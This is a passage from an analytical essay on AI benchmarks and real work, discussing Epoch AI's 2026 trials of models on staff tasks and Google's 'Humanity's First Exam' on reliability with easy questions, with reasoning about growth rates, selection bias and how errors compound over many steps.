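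Some commentators have used Naam's comparison to argue against short forecasts. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites it in reply to a critic who had pointed to exponential growth in METR's horizons and the capabilities index. The comparison is evidence against treating those horizons as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI today. It is much weaker evidence about when companies will be able to hand over jobs of that length, because a modest difference in growth rate over a few months could easily disappear or reverse.

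### Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI held them to the standards it expects of its staff. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

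*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, even the two tied at the top of the capabilities index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own output would not fix these problems.

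Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although these two leading models had almost the same score on the index.

| Model | Capabilities index | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |

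Both companies' models gained several points on the index between the two rounds, but only Anthropic's improved on Epoch AI's tasks. A gain on the index may therefore be a poor guide to improvement in a particular kind of office work. Claude's strength in long tasks that involve using software may also have helped it on Epoch AI's tasks.

Two rounds about a month apart are not enough to estimate a growth rate, and an average over only 11 tasks is imprecise. If a model's scores on individual tasks typically vary by 25 points, chance alone will often move its average by seven or eight points. People also grade the work by hand, so small changes in their judgment could look like progress.

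Measured progress depends even more on the choice between the average score and the employee standard. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested AI on some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. By the employee standard, AI made no progress between February and November, but the best average score rose 17 points in the last month alone. An employer who needs finished work may notice no improvement until a model meets the standard, and then find that it can suddenly do several tasks.

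Hong and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks and jobs partly to how researchers design benchmarks. Many benchmarks compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and most include only tasks that are easy to grade. AI can therefore improve rapidly on a benchmark while the scores show little about how much human work remains.

### Reliability on easy questions

Much real work requires getting simple things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released on 24 November 2026, tests this with 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* contrasts the exam with benchmarks that measure the hardest problem a model can solve once.

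Google tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Google counted an answer as correct only if the model was also right on repeated tries and on slightly altered versions of the question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

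Random slips would produce a drop of this size over about five attempts. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all five right 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). If the model always failed the same 3% of questions, its score would stay at 97% however often Google repeated them. The results therefore suggest that the model sometimes answers correctly at least some of the questions it gets wrong.

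Occasional errors are a serious problem in long tasks. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of 50 steps, and no way to correct a mistake, would finish the task only 22% of the time. At 99%, it would finish 61% of the time. A two-point gain that would barely show on a single-try benchmark can therefore nearly triple the number of completed tasks, so progress on real work could speed up just as such a benchmark saturates. The effect is smaller in practice because agents can often notice and repair their mistakes.

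Google says that leading models have made significant progress on the exam over the past six months, but its choice of questions may exaggerate that progress. Google built the exam from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. Suppose two equally good models each miss a random 5% of everyday questions. On a test made up of the first model's mistakes, the first would score 0% and the second 95%. This selection may account for some of newer models' lead over older ones.

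Google has invited the public to submit, by 15 December, more everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so the selection will continue. The new questions will keep the exam from saturating, but they will lower the scores of the models that people used to find them. The exam can measure how fast reliability is improving only if Google also keeps testing new models on the original 544 questions.
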